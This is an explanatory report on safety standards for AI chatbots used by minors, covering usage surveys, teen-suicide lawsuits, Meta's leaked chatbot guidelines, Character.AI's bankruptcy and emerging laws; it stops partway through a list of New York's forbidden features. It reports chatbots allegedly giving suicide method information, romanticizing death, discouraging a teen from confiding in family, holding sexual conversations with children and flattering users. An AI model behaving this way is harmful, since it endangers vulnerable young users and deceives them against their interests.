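# Safety Standards for AI Chatbots Used by Children and Teenagers

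## The products, their young users and the events behind the new rules

An AI chatbot is a product that converses with users in writing or speech. It uses a language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text. OpenAI's ChatGPT made chatbots of this kind familiar after its release in November 2022, and minors (people under 18) soon began using them for homework, advice and company. Most rules specific to minors date from 2025 and 2026, after families had sued over the deaths of teenagers and a leaked document had shown what one large company allowed its chatbots to say to children.

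### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one (usually with some randomness), adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. Because the model generates each reply this way instead of looking up a stored answer, the same question can get a safe reply one time and an unsafe one the next, so a single good reply proves little. The text so far includes as much of the conversation as the model can process at once, so a model that refuses a request in the first message may comply with it two hundred messages later. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

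The company can shape a chatbot's replies at several points, starting with training. After a model has learned to predict text, the developer trains it further on sample conversations and on people's ratings of alternative replies, which makes it more likely to give the kind of reply that raters prefer. Most refusals come from this stage. So does some sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, because raters often like agreement.

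The system prompt is a block of instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's messages and that the user normally does not see. The operator is the company that offers the chatbot to the public, and it may rent the model from another company. The same model can play a tutor or a flirtatious vampire, depending on the system prompt. Filters are separate programs that scan the user's messages or the model's replies, and they can block a reply or display a crisis line. The model itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, but many products store notes or old chats and paste the relevant parts into later prompts. This persistent memory lets a chatbot refer to an exam or a breakup that the user mentioned in an earlier conversation.

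An operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, while retraining a model takes far longer. Either change can alter a product's behavior while its name stays the same, so a certification of an earlier version may not apply to the current one.

### Kinds of product

General assistants such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are designed for many tasks, and companionship is not the main one. Companion chatbots can meet social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Replika offers a single persistent friend or partner, and Character.AI offers a huge catalog of characters, most of them written by users. Social media companies have added chatbots to apps teenagers already had, as Snap did with My AI and Meta did on Instagram and WhatsApp. Schools license tools such as Khan Academy's tutor Khanmigo, where a teacher or administrator can often see the conversations.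 Toy makers have put language models into plush animals and robots for children too young to type. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that one such teddy bear had discussed sexual topics with testers.

The distinction between assistants and companions is the most important one for drafting a rule, and the hardest to draw. A general assistant with a warm manner and persistent memory can do most of what a companion app does, so some laws cover it too. A definition based on how a company markets its product will leave out teenagers who treat ChatGPT as a best friend.

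### Who uses them, and for what

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. In the report it published that December, 64% said they used chatbots, and about three in ten did so daily. Use rose with age, from 57% at 13 and 14 to 68% at 15 to 17. ChatGPT was by far the most widely used, at 59%, while 9% used Character.AI. A second Pew report, published in February 2026, drew on the same survey, so its figures don't measure any change since 2025. It found that 57% had used chatbots to search for information, 54% for help with schoolwork, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. That 12% represents roughly two and a half million American teenagers.

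In April and May 2025, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 about AI companions. 72% had used one at least once, and 52% used them at least a few times a month. A third had used one for social interaction or relationships.

Set beside Pew's, these numbers seem to show that more teenagers had tried a companion than used any chatbot at all. This is partly because Common Sense counted a single try. The wording probably contributed too, since the survey described a companion as roughly a digital friend or character to talk with, which could easily include a chatty session with ChatGPT. The 72% is best read as the share of teenagers who have ever talked to a chatbot socially, and it is a poor guide to how many have an ongoing relationship with one.

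In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, cited a finding that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked chatbots for mental health advice in 2025. An earlier survey of the same age range, conducted by McBain and colleagues in February and March 2025, found that 13% of 1,058 respondents had done so. The share was 22% among 18- to 21-year-olds, so it must have been below 13% among minors. The GAO's figure also includes many adults, so it does not measure use by children alone.

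These figures mostly leave out younger children. In a May 2025 Pew survey of 3,054 parents of children aged 12 or under, about 8% said their child used chatbots, but parents can report only the use they know about.

Each of these surveys relies on what people in one country said about themselves or their children at one time. The surveys are adequate for estimating how many people use chatbots, but they do not record what the chatbots said. They also cannot show whether chatbots make teenagers lonelier or lonely teenagers are more likely to use chatbots.

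### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations, some of them romantic and sexual, with characters on Character.AI. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google. Her claims include product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech.

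In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go forward. She ruled that the app counts as a product where the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app," as quoted in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. A plaintiff can therefore challenge the lack of an age check, for example, more easily than a particular sentence that a character produced. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, stressed that the claims against Google survived because Garcia had adequately alleged that Google knowingly gave significant help, and that the founders remained in the case as individual defendants.

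At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and decides only whether it would amount to a legal claim. Conway made no finding about what caused the death, and nobody will make one in this case. In January 2026 CNN reported that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle several families' suits, including Garcia's. The terms were not disclosed, and a settlement is not in itself an admission of liability.

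### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about methods. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they also allege that OpenAI already had technology to block users seeking copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If they can prove it, that allegation matters for a safety standard because it would show that the company could readily have done more. OpenAI denies responsibility. It told the court in November 2025 that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

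The case is still open. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists it among suits that one San Francisco judge will manage together, so that the parties share evidence-gathering and common legal questions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases at the start of February. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that Judge Ethan Schulman had appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers by August. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), from the local news site The San Francisco Focal, reported that the total had reached 33 by December 1. Not all of the plaintiffs are families of minors.

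The most recent of these cases involving a minor is that of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father told The San Francisco Focal that Mathias started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and photo captions, and that the family "felt that our son is totally safe." The family alleges that ChatGPT became a kind of philosophy mentor, romanticized death, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he asked whether he should kill himself. OpenAI has not yet faced trial over any of these allegations.

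Much depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defect even if it was careful, whereas plaintiffs suing over a service generally have to prove carelessness. OpenAI argues that it provides a service. A Minnesota law journal's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have usually treated software as a service. Conway's ruling in Florida does not bind a California court.

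State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June, and eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits on October 14, 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly allege that the company told the public, and parents especially, that its products were safe when they were not. They also object to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app, and allege that it collected children's data without proper consent. A state can sue over a false promise of safety without having to show that ChatGPT is legally a product.

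### The Meta guidelines

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document for staff and contractors on which chatbot replies the company considered acceptable. One passage allowed a chatbot to engage a child in romantic or sensual conversation. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the examples mistaken and said it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. The rule's existence is therefore undisputed, unlike most of what the lawsuits allege, but the document does not show how often Meta's chatbots actually talked to children in this way. Within weeks a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to the large AI companies, demanding that their chatbots not hold sexual conversations with children.

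### Character.AI's withdrawal and bankruptcy

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18, a step no court had required. It first capped their chat time at two hours a day, then lowered the cap over the following weeks and ended access by November 25. Minors could still use other features, such as making videos and stories. The ban applied only to users the company identified as minors.

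A year later, on October 12, 2026, the company filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware, according to its court notice, reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owed more than $50 million and blamed high development costs. The company's explanation does not mention the loss of its teenage users.

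The company then proposed to sell the platform along with its users' chat histories. Forty-two attorneys general objected on November 23. The platform had more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, and each chat was linked to a profile and an IP address, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The attorneys general said the terms proposed at the time would let the buyer ignore requests to delete data and resell it. The bidder was a shell company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, formed the day before Character.AI selected it. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge made Character.AI reveal who was behind the bidder, an investment firm called Octave Advisors. The court had also ordered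 the appointment of an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale, according to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), a release from Oregon's justice department.

Smirks and Pangs won the Character.ai auction with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney will pay $20 million for a license to some of Character.ai's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that this is a sale to a data buyer and promises that no under-18 accounts or associated data will transfer. The court has not approved either deal and will hear both on December 7 and 8.

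That promise meets the most obvious objection, but it leaves two gaps. First, a 14-year-old who signed up with a false birth date is recorded as an adult, and adult accounts do transfer to the buyer. Second, the buyer gets the AI models, and deleting a child's chats does not remove what a model has already learned from them. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the court should establish before the sale whether the company built the models on data it had no right to collect.

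### Who sets the standards

No single body decides what a chatbot must do to be safe for a minor. Legislatures pass statutes, and the measures at issue include Adam's Law and New York's S9051B. Courts decide after the fact whether a company failed in its duty to a user, but a settlement sets no precedent. Companies write the instructions used day to day, mostly in private, and the Meta document is one example. Professional bodies such as the American Psychological Association publish advice that operators don't have to follow.

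Independent testers have no legal power either, but officials can use their results. The US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America tested a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist, and it told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Jones reports that state attorneys general quoted that line in a filing to the bankruptcy court.

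## What is expected of search engines, social media and games, and what carries over to chatbots

Anyone writing a safety standard for chatbots has to decide early what to compare them with. A chatbot answers questions as a search engine does, and it can hold a teenager's attention for hours as social media can, or play a character as a game can. These older products already have rules for minors, but the rules differ a lot. In the United States, a search engine can link a child to a dangerous page with little legal risk, while Meta has agreed to lock teenagers out of Instagram overnight unless a parent lifts the block.

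One request shows the differences. Suppose a 14-year-old wants to know how to lose weight fast. She may be a wrestler trying to make a weight class, a doctor may have told her to lose weight, or she may be developing an eating disorder. She would probably use the same words in each case.

### Search engines

Google turns on SafeSearch, which filters explicit results, for signed-in users it believes are under 18. For everyone else, it blurs explicit images by default. When someone searches for ways to die by suicide, Google and Microsoft's Bing show a crisis line above the results. In the United States, the companies adopted these measures largely by choice.

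Britain has made similar measures a legal duty. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires search services to minimize the risk that children encounter harmful material in results. Social media platforms have a stricter duty to prevent children from encountering the worst material (pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders). The weaker duty suits search engines, which index pages they neither write nor host. Ofcom, the regulator, set out practical steps in codes that took effect in July 2025. Under the codes, large search engines should filter the worst material for any user they believe to be a child, and the user should not be able to turn the filter off. They should also show crisis information when someone searches about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

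Australia's search code, in effect since December 2025, sets stricter age requirements. Search engines must use age assurance on logged-in account holders and apply the strictest filter to those who are probably minors. They must also blur pornographic and very violent images by default for people who are not logged in.

American law mainly protects search engines from liability. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The protection does not cover material the service itself created or developed, even in part.

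The 14-year-old who types her question into a search engine gets links to a health service, a magazine, perhaps a forum, and some advertisements for diet products. She can see who published each one and compare them. A search that mentioned purging might bring up a helpline, but "lose weight fast" is probably too ordinary to do so. The search engine doesn't ask why she wants to know, and isn't expected to.

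### Social media

Unlike search engines, which respond to queries, social media feeds show the next item without the user requesting it. Recent rules therefore cover how platforms are built as well as what they show.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, has applied its Children's Code since September 2021. Under the code, companies must use high privacy settings by default and should not nudge children into giving up data. The code covers online services that children are likely to use, so it already applies to most chatbots. Ofcom, another British regulator, tells social media platforms in its own codes to use effective age checks if they allow the worst categories of material, and to adjust their recommendation algorithms to keep such material out of children's feeds.

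The European Commission published guidelines in July 2025 on how platforms should protect minors under the Digital Services Act. It asks platforms, by default, to make minors' accounts private and to switch off features that encourage excessive use, including autoplay, push notifications and "streaks" that count consecutive days of contact. The Commission also asks for safeguards around AI chatbots built into platforms. The guidelines are not themselves binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform complies with the Act.

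American states have focused on algorithmic feeds, in which a platform selects posts for each user based on past behavior. New York passed a law in 2024 that lets parents decide whether their children receive posts suggested by an algorithm, according to the Associated Press' *California governor signs law to protect children from social media addiction*. California followed that September with SB 976, which from 2027 bars platforms from giving a user an "addictive feed" unless they have verified that the user is an adult or has a parent's consent, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New California law targets ‘addictive’ social media for minors*. In 2025 a federal appeals court let most of SB 976 stand but blocked a provision on hiding like counts from minors. A later California law, AB 56, requires platforms to show minors a health warning when they open the app and again after three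 hours of use, according to JURIST's *California governor signs law requiring social media to put health warning labels*.

The newest California law is AB 1709, enacted on September 10, 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1709*, 2026). It began as a ban on social media accounts for anyone under 16, a policy Australia already has. In its analysis of the April version, the California Legislature stressed that platforms with chronological feeds would be exempt and that minors could still look things up on social media without an account. Lawmakers then rewrote the bill to prohibit platforms from offering addictive design features to users under 16.

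People who followed the bill disagree about how much that changed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), which helped negotiate the amendments, praised the legislature for regulating design while preserving young people's access. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, still called the amended bill a ban, because a platform may keep a 15-year-old's account only if it removes features such as the addictive feed. Who is right depends partly on whether companies find the reduced version worth running. The problem is sharper for companion chatbots, because a rule against features can effectively ban one product while requiring only minor changes to another. A homework tutor would still work without persistent memory and an affectionate manner, but there might be little left of Replika.

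California's governor signed AB 1709 alongside a law limiting teenagers' interactions with chatbots, as MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reported.

Congress has been stuck on the broader question of whether to impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) compared the two versions of the Kids Online Safety Act in June. The Senate version would make platforms responsible for preventing harms that include eating disorders, compulsive use, anxiety and depression. The House version drops the duty of care and calls for "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against a shorter list of harms, which covers threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling and deceptive financial practices but not eating disorders.

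On social media, the 14-year-old may never ask her question. If she lingers over one weight-loss video, the feed is likely to show her more. A month of these videos can do damage even if none of them is extreme, so a moderator who checks posts one at a time could approve every one and miss the problem.

### The 2026 trials over addictive design

For years, Section 230 protected internet companies from many lawsuits over harmful posts because other people had written the posts. Plaintiffs' lawyers responded by suing over what the companies had built themselves.

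The first of these cases to reach a jury concerned a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley. She blamed the platforms for an addiction that began in her childhood and for making her mental health worse. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July. Throughout the trial, their lawyers questioned whether the evidence involved content that Section 230 protects, so the appeal may show how well a court can separate a feed's design from the posts in it.

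No second verdict has followed in Los Angeles. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district chosen settled with all the companies. Jury selection for a trial of two more teenagers' claims began in late October. Meta settled with both, and Snap, the last defendant, settled on November 2, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026). Thousands of similar suits are pending.

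State governments have won far more money. A trial of several states' claims against Meta opened in federal court in Oakland on August 18 and ended eight days later in a settlement with 51 attorneys general. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes for users under 18, including:

- a limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift;
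- no notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours, by default;
- no displayed like counts and no cosmetic-surgery filters;
- an answer within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content.

The two hours cover Instagram and Facebook together, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes*. EPIC notes that an independent auditor will check compliance for five years. The settlement also gave the states something close to the like-count rule that the appeals court had blocked in California's statute, since companies can agree to restrictions that a legislature might be unable to impose.

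Published maximums for the settlement range from $17 billion to $18 billion. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* gives New Jersey's figures, a minimum of $12.1 billion and a maximum of $17.1 billion. Most of the difference between these two seems to be the roughly 30% that Meta owes only if TikTok and YouTube adopt matching restrictions and also make payments. The settlement does not affect lawsuits by individuals and school districts.

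New Mexico stayed out because it had already won. A jury there found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law at $5,000 each, which comes to $375 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million after ruling that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a continuing danger that a court can order someone to clean up. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, likens this to the treatment of lead paint makers and polluting factories. The judge also rejected Meta's Section 230 defense. He ordered a limit of 90 hours a month for minors, warnings on the platforms and restrictions on AI chatbots, so a social media case has already produced rules for chatbots. The order applies only in New Mexico and has no deadline, and Meta said it would appeal, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge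 ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. (A $25 billion penalty that another New Mexico ruling imposed on Meta in October concerned privacy and hate speech.)

Florida also stayed out of the settlement because its attorney general thought it was too weak, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026).

None of this binds a court hearing a chatbot case, and standard-setters should be careful about borrowing the numbers. Ninety hours a month is about three hours a day, 50% more than Meta's new two-hour default. Meta's limit will fall to one hour if rival platforms accept similar terms, so it looks like the result of bargaining and is a poor guide to how much use is safe. Scientific American (2026) noted that research on social media itself is mixed, with some of it pointing to addictive effects and some to better well-being among moderate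 users.

### Games

Game ratings depend on someone examining a game before it goes on sale. In North America, the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) assigns labels such as T for teenagers and M for ages 17 and up. Most of Europe uses PEGI, which rates games 3, 7, 12, 16 or 18. Publishers answer detailed questions about violence, sex, language and gambling, and for many games they also supply footage. American ratings are voluntary, but the big stores and console makers require them. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors, holding that games are protected speech.

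Game ratings work because developers write the dialogue in advance. They work badly for what players say to each other, which is the part of a game most like a chatbot conversation. The ESRB attaches a notice that it does not rate these online interactions.

PEGI's newest criteria, which apply to games submitted from June 2026, cover purchases, incentives to return and online chat as well as what a game depicts. A game that sells random items is rated 16 by default. A game with time-limited purchase offers is rated at least 12. Rewards for returning every day lead to a rating of 7, or 12 if players lose something by staying away. A game with online chat and no way to block or report other players is rated 18.

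The random items are usually loot boxes, which players buy without knowing what is inside. Belgium's gambling regulator treated paid loot boxes as illegal gambling in 2018. In January 2025 the maker of Genshin Impact agreed to pay the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) $20 million and to stop selling loot boxes to players under 16 without a parent's consent.

The FTC's largest case of this kind was against Epic Games, which makes Fortnite. Epic agreed in December 2022 to pay $520 million. Of that, $275 million was a penalty for collecting children's data without parental consent, and $245 million was for refunds to players who had made unwanted purchases because of confusing buttons. The FTC also objected that Fortnite's voice and text chat was on by default, which exposed children to strangers. Epic had to turn it off by default for children and teenagers.

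China directly limits when minors may play online games. Since 2021 they have been allowed to play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, and players must register under their real names. An earlier rule, from 2019, limited minors to 90 minutes on most days. In 2023, Zendle and colleagues reported that they had analyzed billions of hours of play and found no credible evidence that the 2019 rule reduced heavy gaming. Their data covered players of all ages, so they could have missed a drop among minors, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a legal limit changes behavior.

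In a conventional game, the 14-year-old can't get an answer to her question unless a writer anticipated it. She could ask another player in the chat, but her parents couldn't learn from any rating what that player might reply.

### The four products compared

| | Search engines | Social media | Games | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who makes the content** | Other websites; the search engine ranks it | Mostly other users; the platform ranks it | The developer, before release; other players in live chat | The operator's chosen model, during the conversation |
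| **What triggers a duty** | Harmful pages in results; searches about suicide or self-harm | Minors' use of the service; features such as algorithmic feeds | A release, a purchase or the collection of a child's data | Depends on the law: the type of product, the user's age or signs of danger |
| **Limits on engagement** | None specific to search | Limits on feeds and notifications; time limits for Meta's teenage users | Legal playing hours in China; higher PEGI ratings for pressure to return | Break reminders for minors in California; rules vary elsewhere |
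| **Age checks** | Age assurance for logged-in users in Australia; mostly account details elsewhere | Increasingly a legal requirement | Store and console settings; real names in China | Age prediction at some companies; legal requirements vary |
| **How people measure harm** | The harmful material that results contain | Surveys, company research and hours of use | Review before release; spending and hours of play | Test conversations, reported incidents and lawsuits |
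| **Who enforces** | Ofcom and Australia's eSafety Commissioner; few US rules | European regulators; US states, judges and juries | Rating boards and stores; the FTC; Chinese authorities | State attorneys general, the FTC and private plaintiffs |

### Which expectations hold for a chatbot

Search engines enjoy limited liability because other people write the pages and nobody could check billions of them in advance. The first reason doesn't apply to sentences that a chatbot composes. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court argument in 2023 that AI which generates new content goes beyond what Section 230 protects. A judge's remark at a hearing has no legal force, but Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 when it asked the court to dismiss Megan Garcia's suit. The second reason applies in part. A chatbot's operator can't read every reply before it goes out, but it can train,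 instruct, filter and test the model, while a search company has no such control over other people's websites.

A chatbot that summarizes web pages and links to them is closer to a search engine. Ofcom said in November 2024 that a chatbot that searches several websites can count as a search service under the Online Safety Act. The same chatbot may therefore count as a search service when it looks something up but not when it answers from its model alone. A child can't be expected to notice the change, so a safety standard should apply to both kinds of answer.

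Filters and crisis panels carry over easily, since the reasons for them (a child may come across something dangerous, and some questions are themselves signs of danger) apply at least as strongly to a chatbot. But a chatbot can have more information than a search engine, which usually has only a few words to go on. By her tenth message, the 14-year-old may have given her height and weight and mentioned that she skipped lunch. The model uses those details to write its next reply, so the operator can hardly argue that they were unavailable for a safety check.

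The purpose of the rules on feeds applies to chatbots, but their wording does not. Lawmakers restrict feeds because companies profit from use that children find hard to stop. A chatbot has no feed and nothing to autoplay, so a statute that lists those features would not cover it. A chatbot can instead prolong use through the conversation, by ending every reply with a question or playing a character who seems hurt when the user says goodbye. PEGI's rule on penalties for staying away fits chatbots better than any of the feed laws because it describes the pressure on the player without naming a particular piece of software.

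Time limits carry over less well. Two hours on Instagram is mostly leisure, but two hours on ChatGPT might be spent on a chemistry assignment, and a daily cap would restrict schoolwork along with leisure. A cap makes more sense for an app that offers only companionship. Hiding like counts makes no sense for a private chat, which has no audience.

Privacy also weakens user reporting, a safeguard that social media rules rely on. Other users can see a public post and report it, but only the child and the operator can see a conversation with a chatbot. A child who has grown fond of a character has little reason to complain about it, so a promise to answer reports within six hours would do little for her. The operator has to look for problems itself, which intrudes on privacy in a way that a public platform can partly avoid.

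A single age rating before release is the expectation that most clearly does not carry over to chatbots. The ESRB can rate a game because its script stays the same after release, but a chatbot responds differently to each user and its behavior can change overnight. A label could cover a chatbot's more stable features, such as whether it keeps memories between conversations or permits romantic role-play. The rest could be tested repeatedly.

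The purchase rules can carry over with almost no change, because a child who can't judge the odds of a loot box is no better at judging a companion chatbot that charges per message for affection. The advertising rules need one adjustment. The FTC has long told search engines to set paid results apart with labels and shading, and ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) proposes similar disclosure for chatbots. But a chatbot's reply could itself contain an advertiser's message. If the 14-year-old's meal plan recommends a brand of diet shake because the brand paid, the disclosure has to be in the reply, not just in a label at the edge of the screen.

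*From Protecting Kids Online to Regulating AI Companions* (Engle) describes a risk matrix from the industry group BBB National Programs for AI products that children use. The matrix already borrows from the UK Children's Code, the FTC's guides on endorsements and the US law on collecting data from children under 13. It was not designed specifically for chatbots. Its main recommendations, such as parental consent, clear disclosure and limits on targeting, come largely from privacy and advertising law, which offers less guidance on what a chatbot's reply should contain.

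### Whether chatbots need a stricter standard

The argument for asking more of chatbots starts with the operator's control over what the chatbot says. If a girl finds a page about 500-calorie diets through a search engine, the search company can say that it did not write the page. If a chatbot writes the diet, adjusts it to her weight and praises her the next day for sticking to it, its operator has no comparable excuse. She also sees one answer instead of ten, with no author whose motives she could question, so she loses protections that search results gave her by accident. Nobody else is likely to see the exchange either.

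Control over a chatbot's answers can also help a girl who asks about losing weight. The chatbot can ask why she wants to, which no search engine or feed does, and suggest a doctor or a parent if her answer is worrying. A standard so strict that operators block the whole subject would send her back to search results and forums. Chatbots should be compared with what she would find there, and a good one could easily do better.

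The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, makes the fullest case against reusing social media rules for chatbots. It considers those rules bad to begin with and a worse fit for chatbots, and it recommends parental controls, digital literacy, clearer definitions and industry standards instead. Like advocates of stricter rules, however, ITIF supports crisis referrals for children who express suicidal thoughts and accepts that some reward schemes exploit children's inability to see that a product is manipulating them. Its example is a companion that turns "sad" when a user fails to log in.

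ITIF's objection to the language of addiction is partly right. It argues that every cigarette contains the same harmful compounds, whereas chatbots differ from one another, so evidence that one is harmful doesn't show that the rest are. This is a good reason to test products individually, but it doesn't justify leaving them alone. The Los Angeles jury found two companies negligent toward one user without having to decide that social media is like tobacco.

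ITIF also argues from user preferences that sycophancy should not be restricted. It notes that many people kept the algorithmic feed when Meta let them switch to a chronological one in 2023, and it cites a study in *Science* which found that people prefer sycophantic AI models even when the advice is bad. The study's finding supports restricting sycophancy at least as well. If users reward flattery that comes with bad advice, competition will push operators to provide it, and a 14-year-old who wants to hear that skipping meals shows willpower will prefer the chatbot that tells her so.

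ITIF is more persuasive on time limits. Children can get around a government cap by opening a second account or borrowing a parent's, and courts may see the cap as a restriction on speech. ITIF would leave break reminders to the companies, as streaming services do when they ask whether anyone is still watching.

Parental controls can't do everything ITIF expects of them. A parent can set a bedtime or turn off rewards, but can't review the wording of each reply without reading the conversation. ITIF itself opposes making companies collect children's chat logs, because some parents don't have their children's interests at heart. That leaves the operator responsible for what the chatbot tells the child.

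The strongest point in ITIF's paper is its warning that a vague duty of care would make companies overcorrect and cut minors off from useful material on mental health, sexuality and eating disorders. (The paper describes the House package as containing such a duty, but Roll Call reported that the House had dropped it.) This is a serious worry for social media, because a platform that is unsure about a post on dieting can do little except show it, demote it or remove it. A chatbot's operator has more options, because it can train the model to explain to a teenager why crash diets fail and ask what prompted the question, while declining to give a daily calorie target. A duty of care would therefore not force the operator to choose between supplying a starvation diet and refusing to discuss dieting, though it would still need clearer terms than the Senate's list of harms provides.

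## The kinds of rule written for chatbots

A duty of care is one of five forms that rules for chatbots have taken. Lawmakers have also tried to keep minors out, ban certain features from minors' chatbots, require reasonable precautions and audit them, and put parents in charge. The form affects what counts as a violation. If a chatbot tells a 14-year-old that her diet shows real willpower, that reply alone may break New York's new law, but a California court would ask what the operator had done to prevent it.

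American states are writing most of the rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports that 12 states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July.

Most of the new laws go further than California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes it as the first companion chatbot law with protections tailored to minors. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), an operator that knew a user was a minor had to disclose that the user was talking to an AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. Anyone injured by a violation could sue for actual damages or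 $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater (Morrison Foerster, *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*). The law's weakness was that these duties applied only if the operator knew the user was a minor, so a company that never asked about age owed minors little more than it owed adults.

### Keeping minors out

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, the bill would ban companion chatbots for everyone under 18 and make operators of nearly all chatbots verify their users' ages. A chatbot would have to repeat every 30 minutes that it isn't human. Courts could fine a company up to $100,000 for knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that solicits sexual conduct from minors or encourages suicide.

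Some companies exclude minors even though no law requires it. Anthropic allows only adults to use its Claude app, and Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to minors in 2025.

Excluding minors is the easiest rule to state, and an inspector can check it without deciding how much flattery is too much. But it protects only the minors it keeps out. A 15-year-old who passes as an adult gets the adult product, with its romantic characters and long memory, and the operator has had no reason to build a safer one. Exclusion also denies minors the chatbot's benefits, which may be a small loss if the product is a flirtatious character and a large one if it is a general assistant that explains chemistry.

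### Listing forbidden features in New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on October 28, 2026. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), makes it unlawful to give a minor a chatbot with "unsafe AI companion features." Eleven of its twelve categories describe things a chatbot might do at any point in a conversation:

- suggest that it is a human being, real or fictional, or that it is alive or has feelings;
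- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority;
- offer personal opinions or make emotional appeals;
- flatter the user;
- ask about the user's emotions, or comment on them, without a prompt;
- use health or personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session;
- deceive minors about being a machine without feelings;
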